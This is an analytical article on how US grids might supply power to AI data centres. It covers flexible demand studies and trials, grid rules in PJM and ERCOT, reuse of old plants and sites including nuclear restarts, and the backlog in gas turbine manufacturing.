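SemiAnalysis sells the model behind these estimates and research on companies that supply on-site power, and a grid shortage makes both more valuable. Official evidence partly supports its conclusion. Auctions in PJM, the largest US grid, show a shortfall starting in 2027. NERC's 2025 assessment, which SemiAnalysis also cites, found that 13 of 23 areas in North America face shortfalls over the next decade. That is a slower and less widespread problem than a national deficit by 2027.

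A national total is also of limited use to a developer. Spare capacity in one region can serve another only if there are lines to carry it. Utilities often do not know exactly how much spare capacity they have, and SemiAnalysis says the best developers find "hidden" headroom that others miss.

### Why a grid with no headroom is idle most of the time

Headroom describes the few hours when supply is tightest. A grid's load factor, its average demand divided by its peak demand, shows how much of the system customers use over the whole period. *Rethinking Load Growth* (Norris, Profeta and colleagues, 2025) puts the average load factor of 22 US grid areas at 53% between 2016 and 2024. An area with that load factor and a peak of 100 GW would have an average demand of 53 GW. When demand is average, some of the idle plants would be under repair, and some solar and wind farms would lack sun or wind,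 but many other plants could run if there were demand for their power.

A data centre that always draws full power adds to peak demand, so the region has to build more capacity to supply it. If it cut its demand in the tightest hours, it could use plants that would otherwise sit idle for the rest of the year. Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated how much of this flexible demand the existing system could take.

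They collected nine years of hourly demand for the 22 areas, which together account for 95% of peak demand in the continental United States. For each area they took the highest summer and winter peaks in the data as the most the system could serve in those seasons. They then added a constant new load to every hour. Whenever the total went above the limit, they assumed the new load would drop by exactly the excess. The curtailment rate is the share of its maximum yearly energy that the new load gives up:

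curtailment rate = sum over all hours of max(0, D + L − T) ÷ (8,760 × L)

Here D is existing demand in a given hour, L is the new load and T is the seasonal limit. With a limit of 100 GW, existing demand of 97 GW and a new load of 5 GW, the new load has to drop by 2 GW, or 40%. The researchers averaged the rate over the nine years and searched for the load that would produce a chosen rate.

| Curtailment rate | New load the system could take | Hours a year with some cut | Average length of a cut |
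|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 85 | 1.7 hours |
| 0.5% | 98 GW | 177 | 2.1 hours |
| 1% | 126 GW | 366 | 2.5 hours |
| 5% | 215 GW | 1,848 | 4.5 hours |

At the 0.5% rate, PJM could take about 18 GW, MISO 15 GW, and ERCOT and SPP about 10 GW each. Some users already accept interruptions for a similar number of hours. Two California utilities run programmes that let them interrupt industrial and other large customers for up to 180 hours a year.

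A rate of 0.5% equals about 44 hours of complete shutdown a year, or an average cut of roughly 25% spread over 177 hours. The new load would have to drop by more than a quarter in about 71 of those hours, and by more than half in about 22. It would have to stop drawing from the grid altogether in any hour when existing demand matched its record.

The study leaves out the transmission network, so it misses cases where a data centre could keep a region below its total peak and still overload the line that serves it. It also ignores how fast plants can start and change their output. Norris and colleagues warn that the riskiest hours are moving away from the hours of highest demand as solar and wind grow, so peak demand may become a poor guide to risk. PJM's winter shortages are an example, since plant failures can leave the grid short on a cold morning even when demand is below its record.

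Other assumptions lower the estimate. The study doesn't count the reserves that grids hold above their past peaks, though in PJM these reserves are now smaller than planners want. Spare capacity also shrinks as data centres connect. Each new site that requires full power at all times takes capacity that flexible sites could have shared, so less than 76 GW probably remains today at the 0.25% rate.

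PJM's shortfall of 6.8 GW and the study's 18 GW of room in PJM can both be right, because PJM's requirement assumes that a new data centre draws full power in the worst hours, while the study assumes that it uses less power in those hours.

### Trials with AI clusters

The published trials have been small, and Emerald AI, which makes the software, led them. In May 2025 it tested its system on 256 of Nvidia's A100 GPUs in an Oracle data centre in Phoenix, Arizona. Two local utilities set the target of cutting power by 25% for three hours at times of high demand on their grids, with 15-minute ramps down and up and no surge afterwards. *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues, 2025) reported that the cluster met the target on both test days.

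The software can cut power by lowering the power limit on each GPU, pausing whole jobs, or giving a job fewer GPUs. Users label their jobs by how much slowdown they will accept, from none to 50% over three to six hours, and the software slows or pauses the jobs that can be slowed most, as far as it needs to. In 33 experiments with 212 jobs in total, no job slowed by more than its user had accepted. Small power cuts slowed jobs only slightly, and deeper cuts slowed them more. At moderate power limits, pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a model, slowed more than other work.

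*Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (Williams, Colangelo and colleagues, 2026) describes a second trial, which used 96 newer Nvidia GPUs in London with a total draw of 130 kW. Over five days, Britain's National Grid and EPRI, a US research institute for the power industry, sent 22 requests, some without warning. The software had no advance information about when jobs would start or finish. It cut power by about 30% within 40 seconds in one emergency test and by 40% in about a minute in others. It also held cuts of 10 to 40% for two to ten hours and met more than 200 power targets.

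Software that answers users in real time is harder to slow down, but some of its work can move to another site. In a separate test, the team shifted 10% of a Virginia cluster's requests to a cluster in Illinois while the Virginia grid was near its winter peak. This works only if the second site has spare chips and its grid is not short of power at the same time.

These results show that the control software works and responds well within PJM's proposed five-minute limit, but not that a gigawatt site can do the same. The GPUs in Phoenix would draw only about 0.1 MW at full power, and the largest job used 64 of them. Six to eight jobs of different priority ran at once, so there was always one the software could slow or pause. A company that uses most of a site for one training run has no low-priority work to stop and would have to slow or pause the whole run.

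The depth of the cuts is a bigger problem. Colangelo and colleagues, citing the Duke study, say that cutting power by about 25% for up to 200 hours a year could make room for up to 100 GW of data centres. However, 25% is the average cut in that study. At the 0.5% rate, a site that could never cut more than a quarter would miss its target in about 40% of the hours when cuts are needed. To make the deeper cuts, it would need to stop most of its computing or run its own batteries or generators.

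### Controllable loads in Texas

ERCOT already pays some large users to adjust their demand on instruction. Norris and colleagues report that more than 750 MW of data-mining load had registered for this as of 2023. In one month the Bitcoin miner Riot Platforms earned more from demand response than from mining, at times cutting its electricity use by 95%. Bitcoin miners can stop at any moment without disrupting service to customers, so their record is weak evidence of how AI companies would behave.

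Batch Zero, ERCOT's group study for large users, includes a new option called a provisional controllable load resource. A data centre that chooses it can connect at its full requested size without generators of its own. In return, ERCOT can order it to reduce demand in real time when a transmission line is full. A 150 MW site might have to drop to 100 MW, for example. The restriction eases as the utility completes its upgrades, and ends on a set date. ERCOT's board approved the rules on 1 June 2026 and they took effect on 11 July, according to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues.

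The option deals with the transmission limits that the Duke study left out, because ERCOT orders the cuts when particular lines fill up. But a site in a congested area might face many more hours of cuts than the national averages suggest, so a developer would want an estimate before signing. No data centre has tested the option through the Batch Zero study yet, because it stopped in August.

### Idle chips and contracts

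Small power cuts would cost an AI data centre much less than a delayed grid connection, despite the usual objection that AI chips are too expensive to leave idle. SemiAnalysis estimates that an AI company can earn tens of billions of dollars a year from each gigawatt. At an illustrative $20 billion, a 0.5% curtailment rate would cost about $100 million a year, while waiting another year for a firm connection would cost $20 billion. The loss from curtailment would be somewhat higher than $100 million, because jobs take time to save and restart and user demand may be high in the same hours, but it would still be small compared with the revenue from starting earlier.

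Contracts are a more serious obstacle. One company may own the building, a second rent out the computers and a third run the jobs. The utility makes its agreement with the owner or operator, but only the company running the jobs can say which can wait. Colangelo and colleagues expect that cloud contracts will have to offer customers lower prices or more computing in exchange for flexibility.

Planners need to know that the cut will happen. In its *2027/2028 Base Residual Auction Reserve Target Shortfall Report* (2026), the grid operator PJM accepts that AI work may be more flexible than older kinds of computing, but says that more than 90% of data centre companies' load is continuous and wants them to provide more evidence. SemiAnalysis thinks flexibility could free tens of gigawatts but doubts that many sites will adopt it soon, because of commercial and regulatory constraints.

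### How much credit the rules give

PJM gives some credit for flexible demand through demand response, in which customers offer to cut their use. Demand response made up 5% of the capacity secured for 2028/29. PJM credits it at 91% of the offered cut for that year, so a 1,000 MW data centre that could shut down completely would earn credit for 910 MW. The same site would raise the amount of capacity PJM needs by about 940 MW, so the credit would almost cover the increase. A site of that size that could cut only 25% of its use would earn credit for about 230 MW, and other suppliers would have to provide the remaining 710 MW.

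The rating for demand response drops to 84% in 2030/31 and 75% by 2042/43, partly because PJM assumes customers can cut less in winter than in summer. That makes sense for air conditioning, but a data centre draws nearly as much power in January as in July, so a rating designed for ordinary customers probably undervalues the cuts a data centre can make.

Demand response eases the shortage of power plants, but data centres also want faster connections in exchange for their flexibility. In December 2025 FERC found PJM's rules inadequate for large users located beside power plants, and ordered PJM to offer them new kinds of transmission service. One, similar to the Texas limits on withdrawals, would let a data centre buy firm service for only part of its demand, and PJM would plan lines and capacity for only that part (Perkins Coie, *FERC Orders PJM To Revise Tariff To Accommodate Co-Located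 Load Arrangement*, 2026). Another would let a site connect before the network upgrades are complete if it accepts cuts to its supply until then.

PJM's main proposal for sites without their own generation was to cut them off first in a shortage, but FERC rejected most of that plan in October. In November, PJM asked to start the new transmission services on 16 March 2027, and FERC has not yet ruled on that request.

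## Reusing old power plants, sites and grid connections

A fifty-year-old power plant already has most of the infrastructure that delays a new one, including a substation, large transformers and transmission lines that can carry its full output. It usually also has cooling water and plenty of industrial land, and sometimes a gas pipeline. Even if the boilers and turbines are nearly worthless, a developer who takes over the site can avoid much of the wait for transformers and new lines.

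A grid connection also comes with legal rights. In PJM, a plant holds capacity interconnection rights, which set how many megawatts planners count on it to deliver when supply is tight. An owner who closes a plant normally has a year to transfer those rights or apply to reuse them before they lapse. A second generator can also share the connection of a gas plant that runs only a few hundred hours a year, as long as their combined output stays within the original limit. In April 2026 FERC accepted PJM rules that let new plants serving a neighbouring data centre share a connection in this way, according to National Law Review's *FERC Provides Further Guidance on Co-Located Load Interconnection*.

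Data centres can reuse old grid capacity too. Amazon began building its New Carlisle site in Indiana in spring 2024, and the site passed 1 GW about two years later without any new power plants or high-voltage lines. Cleanview's *Eight New Gas Plants Will Power Amazon's Next Wave of Data Centers* attributes this to lines and grid capacity left over from the coal era. Amazon prefers such sites, but they have become harder to find. Cleanview, which tracks power and data centre projects, counts 17.5 GW of new gas plants that utilities and independent companies are building to serve Amazon.

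New Carlisle used up spare capacity without adding any, whereas restarting a reactor adds electricity to the grid. When a data centre buys the output of a plant that is already running, the plant's former customers have to get their power from somewhere else.

### Data centres beside running plants

A co-located data centre connects on the power plant's side of the point where the plant meets the grid, so it can draw power without using public transmission lines. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, has a deal for 1,200 MW, half the output of Comanche Peak, a nuclear plant in Texas. The plant's owner, Vistra (2024), had already announced that its two reactors were licensed to run until 2050 and 2053, so the deal did not prevent a closure.

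Co-location does little for the balance of supply and demand. PJM's rules count 1,200 MW of nuclear capacity as about 1,150 MW, which the grid loses when the plant starts serving a data centre instead. Connecting the same data centre elsewhere on the grid would raise the capacity PJM needs by about 1,130 MW, so supply for other customers tightens by almost the same amount either way. Co-location can save the time and cost of new lines to the data centre, although the grid may need upgrades elsewhere to bring in replacement power.

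Under Senate Bill 6, which Texas passed in June 2025, an existing power plant needs approval from the Public Utility Commission before it can supply a new large user on its site. The commission can refuse, or attach conditions such as requiring the data centre to cut its demand in an emergency so that the plant's power goes to the grid. The law also lets ERCOT disconnect large users above 75 MW when the grid is under stress.

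The federal dispute began at Talen Energy's Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. AWS bought a data centre and about 1,200 acres beside the plant and considered as many as 15 buildings, according to TechRadar's *AWS is building a massive 36-building, 1,100-acre data center campus in Pennsylvania*. In November 2024 FERC rejected an agreement that would have raised the site's supply from 300 MW to 480 MW. Two utilities had objected that the data centre would benefit from the grid without paying for it. Amazon and Talen then signed a contract for up to 1,920 MW, delivered over the grid.

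FERC's December 2025 order set general terms for co-location in PJM. Every co-located data centre must pay for the services that keep the grid's frequency steady and restart plants after a blackout, even if it draws no power from the grid, according to Mondaq's *FERC Directs PJM To Facilitate Faster Integration Of Large Electric Loads*. A plant that switches from supplying the grid to supplying a neighbouring user must pay for any network upgrades PJM then needs to keep service reliable. Jones Day's *FERC Issues Anticipated Order On Data Center Co-Location In PJM Region* (2026) also cites FERC commissioner David Rosner, who said the main emphasis was on large users building and paying for new generation.

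FERC upheld most of the order in June 2026. It kept a 50 MW threshold that limits how much of their own generation sites can subtract from the demand they are charged for, but exempted some factories whose processes stop when their generator does (National Law Review, *FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located Load, Behind-the-Meter Generation*, 2026). These rules determine who pays for the grid, but do not require anyone to replace the megawatts that a data centre takes from an existing plant.

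Some contracts with running plants add a little power, because the buyer's money pays for better equipment. Amazon's 20-year agreement at Calvert Cliffs in Maryland supports more than $3 billion of investment in a 1,790 MW plant but adds only 190 MW, between 2030 and 2032, according to Fox 5 DC's *Amazon, Constellation back expansion of Maryland’s only nuclear plant*. The owner, Constellation, says the deal also gives it the certainty to renew the plant's licence for another 20 years. Renewal could keep the whole plant open for longer but would not affect supply in 2030, because the present licences run into the mid-2030s. Canary Media's *Constellation and Google go in on nuclear uprates* describes a $4.3 billion deal that will add 890 MW.

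### Restarted nuclear plants

Three closed US reactors, with a combined capacity of 2,255 MW, are being prepared to restart, but none was generating electricity at the start of December 2026.

| Plant | Capacity | Closed | Latest status | Expected restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palisades, Michigan | 805 MW | May 2022 | Fuel loaded, reactor in cold shutdown | No official date; contract to sell power by 1 March 2027 |
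| Crane, Pennsylvania (formerly Three Mile Island 1) | 835 MW | September 2019 | Federal environmental review complete | 2027 |
| Duane Arnold, Iowa | 615 MW | August 2020 | Financing complete, federal approvals pending | Early 2029 |

The reactor, turbine hall and grid connection already exist, so a restart mostly requires inspection, repair, staffing and licensing. Old equipment makes that work hard to schedule. Holtec bought Palisades to dismantle it, then decided to restart it, and at first expected to generate power in autumn 2025. Inspectors then found cracks in about 1,400 tubes in the steam generators, where heat from the reactor boils water for the turbine. In September 2026 Holtec paused fuel loading because a fuel assembly had tipped 30 degrees after workers put it in place. Michigan Public's *Fuel loading to resume at Palisades after workers remove damaged fuel assembly* (2026)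 reported that removing the assembly required a purpose-built canister and approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

On 29 October the US Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, said Palisades would start "in a few weeks", according to WVPE's *Historic Palisades nuclear plant restart may only be weeks away* (2026). A month later all 204 fuel assemblies were in the reactor, but it was still cold and at atmospheric pressure. Holtec still had to finish testing, heat and pressurise the cooling system, start the nuclear reaction, connect the generator to the grid and raise the output in stages, according to World Nuclear News' *Palisades enters cold shutdown on road to restart* (2026).

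NRC inspectors at Palisades found that employees in the supply chain and quality assurance departments hesitated to raise safety concerns for fear of retaliation, though the inspectors found no violations. The National's *Palisades nuclear reactor restart continues despite work environment safety findings* (2026) also quotes Arnie Gundersen, a nuclear engineer who advises opponents of the restart, as saying that nine of 15 reactor operators had failed their exam. The March 2027 date is still possible, but the project has already slipped by more than a year.

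Constellation signed a 20-year contract in September 2024 to sell Crane's output to Microsoft, according to the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Crane Clean Energy Center (CCEC)*. Crane's case shows that a closed plant can lose the right to use its wires while they are still in place. In June 2026 FERC let Constellation transfer 760 MW of capacity interconnection rights to Crane from another plant in Philadelphia, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC and FERC boosts for Crane Clean Energy Center project* (2026). World Nuclear News' *NRC completes environmental review of Crane restart* (2026) reports that the NRC and the Energy Department finished their environmental review in September and found no significant impact.

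The 760 MW being transferred matches the combined size of two old oil- and gas-burning units at Eddystone, near Philadelphia, which their owner had planned to close in 2025. If those units close once Crane takes over their rights, PJM will gain much less than Crane's 835 MW compared with today.

Duane Arnold has the longest wait. Its owner, NextEra, expects the NRC's decisions by January 2028, about a year before the restart, according to Iowa Public Radio's *What restarting the Duane Arnold power plant tells us about nuclear energy* (2026). Google has agreed to buy more than 90% of the output and is planning a data centre nearby. A local cooperative will take about 50 MW. Iowa Public Radio's *U.S. Department of Energy loans $1.9 billion to help restart Duane Arnold* (2026) reports residents' worries that the data centre will raise their bills or get priority in a shortage. Deputy Energy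 Secretary James Danly replied that more generation and more customers would spread the grid's fixed costs and lower rates. This is plausible for the cost of lines, but if the data centre uses nearly all the new power, little will be left to relieve a shortage.

The Energy Department has financed three nuclear restarts, according to Walton (2026), *NextEra secures $1.9B DOE loan for Duane Arnold nuclear restart*. Its $1.9 billion loan for Duane Arnold comes to about $3,100 per kilowatt of capacity. Few other closed reactors could restart, because owners usually start dismantling a plant soon after they close it.

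### Plants kept open past their closing dates

Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the Energy Secretary order a plant to keep running in an emergency. The Energy Department had mostly used this power for short crises such as heatwaves and storms, but in May 2025 it stopped the planned retirement of J.H. Campbell, a 1,420 MW coal plant in Michigan, eight days before Consumers Energy was due to close it. Each order lasts up to 90 days, and the department renewed this one in August and November. It issued a similar order for the two Eddystone units, and in December 2025 added coal units in Washington state, Indiana and Colorado. The 2025 orders covered about 4.3 GW in total.

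Between May and the end of September 2025, Consumers Energy spent $80 million more on running Campbell than it earned from selling the power, or about $600,000 a day. FERC allowed the company to recover the cost from customers across MISO's northern and central states. The consultancy Grid Strategies estimated in August 2025 that keeping every large fossil-fuel plant open past its closing date would cost more than $3 billion a year by the end of 2028.

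Michigan's attorney general and several environmental groups challenged the Campbell orders in court, arguing that there was no emergency. Consumers Energy had already bought a gas plant to replace Campbell, and MISO had approved the closure. The department answered that the region risked running short of power. Its case is stronger in PJM, where the capacity auctions have fallen short of the target, but the two Eddystone units would cover only about a tenth of the latest shortfall.

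Ordering an old unit to stay available also does not make it reliable. The Colorado unit, at the Craig plant, had broken down shortly before the department's order, so its owners had to pay to repair a plant they had wanted to close.

Delaying a power plant's closure raises forecasts of spare capacity, even though it adds no power compared with today, because planners have already subtracted plants that are due to close. Keeping 1 GW of coal plants open lets a region connect nearly as much new demand as replacing them with 1 GW of gas plants, and years earlier. For this reason, some utilities have postponed closures without being ordered to.

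### Homer City and other retired sites

The largest reuse of a retired plant is at Homer City, about 50 miles east of Pittsburgh, where a 2 GW coal station ran from 1969 to 2023. Homer City Redevelopment, with money from the investment firm Knighthead Capital Management, is replacing it with a $10 billion gas plant of about 4.4 or 4.5 GW, depending on the source. The company announced the project in April 2025 and received an air permit that November. By October 2026, more than 2,000 people were working on the site and the first of seven gas turbines was on its foundation, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *Homer City Update* (2026). A second turbine was in place by the time WPXI published *Homer City Energy Campus installs first equipment* (2026).

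The plant had no announced customer for more than a year, so Thomas's *Bypassing the Grid*, an analysis for Cleanview of data centres that plan their own power plants, listed it among the less certain projects. AWS confirmed its interest in August 2026 and then filed plans for 36 data centre buildings. The county has until 12 January 2027 to review them. Most of the electricity will go to AWS and more than 1 GW to the grid. Since the old station could send 2 GW down its lines, the new plant can probably export that much without major new transmission, even though it is more than twice the old station's size.

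The developers expect first power in 2027, and Thomas expects the full plant to be finished in about 2029. Large combined-cycle plants usually take about two years to complete after their turbines arrive, which fits the later date. Each turbine produces a little under 400 MW without its steam equipment, so the two already in place could supply less than 0.8 GW if they started early in simple-cycle mode.

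All of the plant's output will be new to the system, but other customers may gain little from it in the long run. PJM rates combined-cycle plants at 73% for 2030/31, so the plant's 4.4 GW counts as about 3.2 GW. If AWS eventually draws 3.4 GW around the clock, it will raise PJM's requirement by about 3.2 GW, cancelling the gain. PJM could benefit for some years before that, since AWS plans to build in four stages and finish in June 2036.

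Reusing the site has not avoided opposition. Challenges to the air permit continue, and the developers still need a change to their wastewater permit. *What Is Happening in Homer City?* (2026), a fact sheet by Concerned Residents of Western PA, which opposes the project, cites estimates from the environmental law group Earthjustice. They suggest the plant could take up to 34 million gallons of water a day from Two Lick Creek, lose 27 million of it to evaporation, and emit 10.5 million tons of greenhouse gases a year. The creek is part of the old site's appeal, but a bigger plant can put more strain on it.

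Smaller projects add units to sites that are still running. Vistra is building two gas units with a combined 860 MW at its Permian Basin plant in west Texas, more than tripling the site's capacity, and expects them to run in 2028 (Office of the Texas Governor, *Governor Abbott Announces Texas Energy Fund Loan*, 2026). Old industrial sites can also be reused. The investment firm Brookfield and NextEra plan a $100 billion campus with 4.6 GW of its own generation at the federal government's former uranium enrichment site in Paducah, Kentucky (Patel, *Brookfield, NextEra to Develop $100B Data Center Campus at DOE's Paducah Site*, 2026). xAI built on the site of the old Southaven power plant in Mississippi.

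### Bitcoin mines converted to AI

Bitcoin miners run warehouses full of specialised computers, often on cheap land near a large substation. AI companies will pay far more for the same grid connection, so miners now lease out their sites. Cipher leased 300 MW to AWS in November 2025. TeraWulf is converting a former coal plant site at Lake Mariner in New York, and by August 2025 it had signed contracts for about 360 MW of computing capacity with the cloud company Fluidstack.

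A company that converts a cryptocurrency mine into an AI data centre usually keeps the land and the substation and rebuilds almost everything else. Mining machines can run in a simple shed with fans, while AI servers need liquid cooling, fast networks and a steadier power supply. The rebuilding can cause delays. In November 2025 the cloud company CoreWeave lowered its revenue forecast because of delays at a data centre in Denton, Texas, that the miner Core Scientific was converting. Some AI customers have become less strict about backup power, which makes conversion easier. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues understand that Cipher's Black Pearl site, which AWS leases, postpones or leaves out the usual diesel generators.

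In early 2024, the US Energy Information Administration found 101 cryptocurrency mining sites that could together draw up to 10.3 GW. That is roughly the most power that converting mines to AI data centres could provide, unless miners obtain larger connections. Conversion adds no generating capacity, and it can make a shortage worse because many miners switch off when supply is tight. If an AI data centre replaces a 500 MW mine and runs through those hours, the region's peak demand rises by as much as 500 MW, even though the connection is the same size.

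### How much reuse could supply by 2030

These estimates use nameplate capacity and assume that projects stay on schedule. They leave out Paducah because the timing of its generation is unclear.

| Form of reuse | Possible supply by 2030 | New to the system? |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts at running plants (Comanche Peak and Susquehanna) | up to 3.1 GW | No |
| Upgrades to running reactors | up to 0.9 GW | Yes |
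| Restarted reactors | 2.3 GW | Yes, but less if Crane replaces Eddystone |
| Plants kept open by the 2025 emergency orders | about 4.3 GW | No, but it prevents a loss |
| New gas plants on old sites (Homer City and Permian Basin) | 5.3 GW | Yes |
| Converted mining sites | up to about 10 GW | No |

The first row is probably too high for 2030, because data centres fill up in stages and the Susquehanna contract allows until 2032 to reach full size. The table also omits smaller deals and closures that utilities have postponed on their own initiative, so the totals are rough.

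The new power totals 7.5 to 8.5 GW, about 40% of the 21 GW of demand that SemiAnalysis expects data centres to add in 2026. More than half of the new power is at Homer City, so a court ruling against that plant's air permit would affect the total more than a further delay at all three reactors.

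## Why a new gas turbine takes years to arrive

An old site can provide land and wires, but a developer who wants more power there still has to buy generators. A large gas plant usually needs a heavy-duty turbine from one of three companies: GE Vernova in the United States, Siemens Energy in Germany or Mitsubishi Heavy Industries in Japan. All three have sold years of output in advance. They are adding factory equipment, but some of the most important parts come from a few suppliers that are also short of capacity.

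### Blades, forgings and metals

The hardest parts to get are large castings and forgings, such as blades and rotors, according to *Turbine Manufacturing is a Limiting Factor in the AI Datacenter Build Out*, a blog post by Instrumental, which sells software to manufacturers. Fixed vanes direct burning gas from the combustion chamber onto the first blades. In GE Vernova's largest turbines, the HA models, the gas reaches about 1,500°C, according to In Practise's *Howmet Single Crystal Blades, AMZN Logistics, Synopsys & Cadence AI Risk*, which draws on interviews with former industry managers. The blades' nickel alloy would melt at that temperature without the cooler air that flows through narrow passages inside them. A ceramic coating also slows the heat.

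Rotation pulls each blade outwards with great force. Ordinary metal consists of many small crystals and slowly stretches along the boundaries between them when very hot. Foundries therefore cast the most heavily stressed blades as a single crystal, which has no such boundaries.

To cast a turbine blade, a foundry starts with a ceramic core in the shape of the cooling passages and moulds wax around it. Workers dip the wax in ceramic slurry again and again to build up a shell, melt the wax out, and then, in a vacuum furnace, pour liquid alloy into the gap. The furnace lowers the mould out of the heat at a few millimetres a minute, so the metal solidifies from the bottom up. A narrow spiral channel at the base lets only one crystal through, which grows until it fills the blade. The foundry dissolves the core with a caustic chemical, X-rays the blade and sends it on for drilling and coating.

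Many blades fail during manufacture, because a core can crack or shift and a stray second crystal can ruin the casting. If a foundry raised its share of good blades from, say, 70% to 90%, it would get 29% more good blades from the same furnaces. Edgar Lara-Curzio of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, who chaired a workshop on the turbine supply chain in spring 2026, wants better yields while the United States waits for new factories. The Vanguard USA summarised the workshop's report, which Oak Ridge announced in October.

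Four companies dominate Western production of these blades and vanes: Howmet Aerospace, Precision Castparts, Consolidated Precision Products and Doncasters. They also supply jet engine makers, and airlines are waiting for large numbers of aircraft, according to Business Report's *AI boom spins up demand for turbine makers*. A former Precision Castparts manager told In Practise that Howmet and Precision Castparts probably hold at least 80% of the single-crystal casting market.

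A turbine maker cannot quickly bring in a new foundry. It has to test the foundry's parts first, because one broken blade can wreck the machine, and single-crystal blades are especially hard to qualify, according to specialists at the research institute EPRI whom POWER Magazine interviewed. They also said that few companies in the world can make the large forgings that form the rotor, and that many of those already serve several turbine makers. A manufacturer that signs up another forge may therefore only be taking capacity from a competitor. The blogger dylanmorri, in *Turbine Tuesday*, puts the queue for the heaviest American presses at two years, though a personal blog is weak evidence for an industry-wide figure.

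The Oak Ridge report also lists scarce materials, including cobalt, yttrium, hafnium, rhenium and tungsten carbide. EPRI's specialists say that raw materials are generally available and that the main effect has been higher costs, partly because battery makers now compete for cobalt. The tighter limit may be the capacity to turn these metals into alloys. New capacity for nickel alloys will start up between late 2027 and 2030, but aircraft makers and the defence industry also want it. Argus Media reports that a fifth vacuum melting furnace in North Carolina will add 8 to 10% to the capacity of ATI, a Texas company, in the second half of 2027.

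Shortages of skilled workers in casting, coating and repair slow all of these steps. Many turbines that power companies installed around 2000 now need major overhauls, which require blades and technicians that are also needed for new machines. GE Vernova has said new equipment may sometimes take priority over upgrades.

Transport adds less time but needs planning. A complete heavy-duty turbine weighs roughly 300 to 500 tonnes, too much for an ordinary lorry. Hauliers move it by ship, barge or special railway wagon, then on a trailer with dozens of axles, and may have to strengthen bridges on the way. Old power plant sites often have an advantage because the routes to them have already carried heavy machines.

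### Two booms that left factories idle

Manufacturers have been slow to expand partly because of what happened after two earlier booms. In the late 1990s many US states opened their electricity markets to competition, and independent companies rushed to build gas plants. Developers opened 58 GW of capacity in 2002, nearly all of it gas. By then the boom was ending. The energy trader Enron had collapsed in December 2001, wholesale power prices had fallen, and lenders were pulling back. By the middle of the decade, yearly additions were well under half the 2002 level. According to *5 year waits and rising costs*, an EPRI column in Utility Dive, demand in that boom came from a single sector, and its collapse left turbine makers with too much capacity.

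Demand recovered in the late 2000s, then weakened as electricity use stagnated in rich countries and wind and solar became cheaper. GE bought the power business of the French company Alstom in 2015, shortly before the market fell further. In November 2017 Siemens estimated that the world would need about 110 large gas turbines a year, while factories could make about 400. Siemens announced about 6,900 job cuts, and GE followed with 12,000 in its power division. In 2018 GE wrote down the value of that division by about $22 billion.

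A company that installs a furnace or machine tool needs many years of orders to pay for it. If it expands too much, it may have to close factories again, whereas expanding too little loses some sales but lets it charge more for the rest. In October 2025 GE Vernova was heading for 20 GW of output a year and did not yet see a reason to go further, Utility Dive reported. It has since set a goal of 30 GW a year by 2030.

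### How much the manufacturers have sold

EPRI counted 100.3 GW of gas turbine orders worldwide in 2025, up from 58.2 GW in 2024. Market analysis presented at the Oak Ridge workshop put the 2025 total at about 103 GW. Takao Tsukui, who runs Mitsubishi's US business, expects orders to pass 100 GW again in 2026, according to 凤凰网's *三菱重工：美国AI数据中心需求拉动燃气轮机订单创新高* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Nikkei Asia interview.

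GE Vernova has the largest order book. Its firm orders and slot reservations nearly doubled from 62 GW in September 2025 to 122 GW in September 2026. The company reported 83 GW at the end of 2025, and the total reached 116 GW in June 2026 (Martucci, 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*). The September 2026 figure is from Zonebourse's *GE Vernova : réaction glaciale de Wall Street malgré de solides résultats*. Siemens Energy's gas turbine backlog was nearing 70 GW (Penrod, 2026, *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing*), and Mitsubishi's large-frame backlog had reached 35 GW (Penrod, 2026, *Mitsubishi’s large-frame gas turbine backlog reaches 35 GW*).

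| Manufacturer | Undelivered capacity | Date |
|---|---|---|
| GE Vernova | 122 GW, including reservations | End of September 2026 |
| Siemens Energy | 69 GW | End of June 2026 |
| Mitsubishi | 35 GW, large turbines only | Reported August 2026 |

Siemens Energy's gigawatt total has probably risen since June. Orders in its gas business grew 45.9% to €32.8 billion in the year to September, according to the Turkish article *Bir yılda 4,1 milyar Euro net kâr! Siemens Energy rekor kırdı*.

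Manufacturers are taking orders much faster than they are shipping turbines. Siemens Energy booked 15 GW and shipped 6 GW in the quarter to June. GE Vernova signed 52 GW of new agreements in the first nine months of 2026, while its total under agreement grew by 39 GW, according to ServerNews' *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд*. The difference, about 13 GW, is presumably mostly deliveries, or around 17 GW a year.

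Dividing the total by yearly output gives a rough length for GE Vernova's queue:

| Capacity under contract | At 20 GW a year | At 24 GW a year | At 30 GW a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 116 GW (June 2026) | 5.8 years | 4.8 years | 3.9 years |
| 122 GW (September 2026) | 6.1 years | 5.1 years | 4.1 years |
| 130 GW (company's minimum for December 2026) | 6.5 years | 5.4 years | 4.3 years |
| 150 GW (company's minimum for December 2027) | 7.5 years | 6.3 years | 5.0 years |

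GE Vernova's output should rise as it works through the queue, so no single column is right. If output rises evenly from 20 GW a year in 2026 to 30 GW a year in 2030 and then stays there, the company would deliver 105 GW from 2027 through 2030, and the last of the 130 GW would leave the factory around October 2031.

### Firm orders, reservations and data centres

Many customers reserve a slot because their project still lacks a permit, a grid connection or a loan, and sign a firm order for a particular machine later. In October 2025, GE Vernova had 29 GW of firm orders and 33 GW of reservations, according to Utility Dive's *GE Vernova bullish on electrical infrastructure as turbine backlog grows* (2025). Scott Strazik, the chief executive, expects the total to be 150 GW at the end of 2027, with at least 90 GW of it firm. That would raise the firm share from 47% to at least 60%.

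Reservations are more likely than firm orders to disappear in a downturn, since the buyer has committed less money. But even firm orders depend on the customer. GE Vernova's contract with the Japanese investment company SoftBank covers slightly less than 8 GW for one site in Ohio, about 6% of GE Vernova's total, and most of the shipments are due in 2028 and 2029. MarketBeat's *GE Vernova Raises Gas Contract Outlook, Sees $250 Billion Backlog by 2027* reports that SoftBank has already paid more than half the price. SoftBank would lose a lot by withdrawing, although GE Vernova could probably resell the turbines.

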